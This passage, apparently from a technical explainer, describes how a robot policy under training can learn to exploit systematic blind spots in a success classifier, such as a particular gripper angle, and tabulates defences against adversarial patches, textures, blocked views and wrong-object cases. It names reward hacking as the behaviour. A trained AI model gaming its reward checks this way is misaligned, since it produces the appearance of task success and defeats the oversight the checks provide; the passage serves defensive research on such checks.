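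If those misses are random, repeating the behaviour earns the reward only one time in 20, so training is unlikely to favour it. If they all involve the gripper at one particular angle, the robot can learn that angle and earn the reward nearly every time. The defence's catch rate would then fall as training went on, even though the defence had not changed. An engineer should therefore test a defence on the trained policy's own episodes and keep updating it, as the methods that retrain a success classifier do.

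The table separates measured results from inferences. Apart from the drawer scores, the measurements come from classifiers and detectors, not from reward models used in training.

| Defence | Small patch | Large texture | Blocked view | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and masking | Measured: helps, but adapted attacks get past many versions | Measured: one outfit beat several defences | Inferred: can't reveal what is hidden | Inferred: no pattern to find |
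| Adversarial training | Measured: helps | Measured: helps against some textures | Inferred: needs labelled examples | Inferred: needs labelled examples |
| Certified masking | Proved: holds for certified pictures, up to a stated size | Inferred: usually too large | Inferred: outside the guarantee | Inferred: outside the guarantee |
| Second viewpoint | Measured: printed patches do less harm from the side | Inferred: helps less | Inferred: helps if it shows the gap | Inferred: little help |
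| Second kind of sensor | Inferred: helps if the pattern doesn't affect it | Inferred: helps if the pattern doesn't affect it | Inferred: depth can show the gap | Inferred: helps only if it tracks the named object |
| Ensemble | Measured: some patches fail on a new model | Inferred: helps if the models err differently | Inferred: little help if all use the same view | Calculated from measured scores: averaging two reward models fails |
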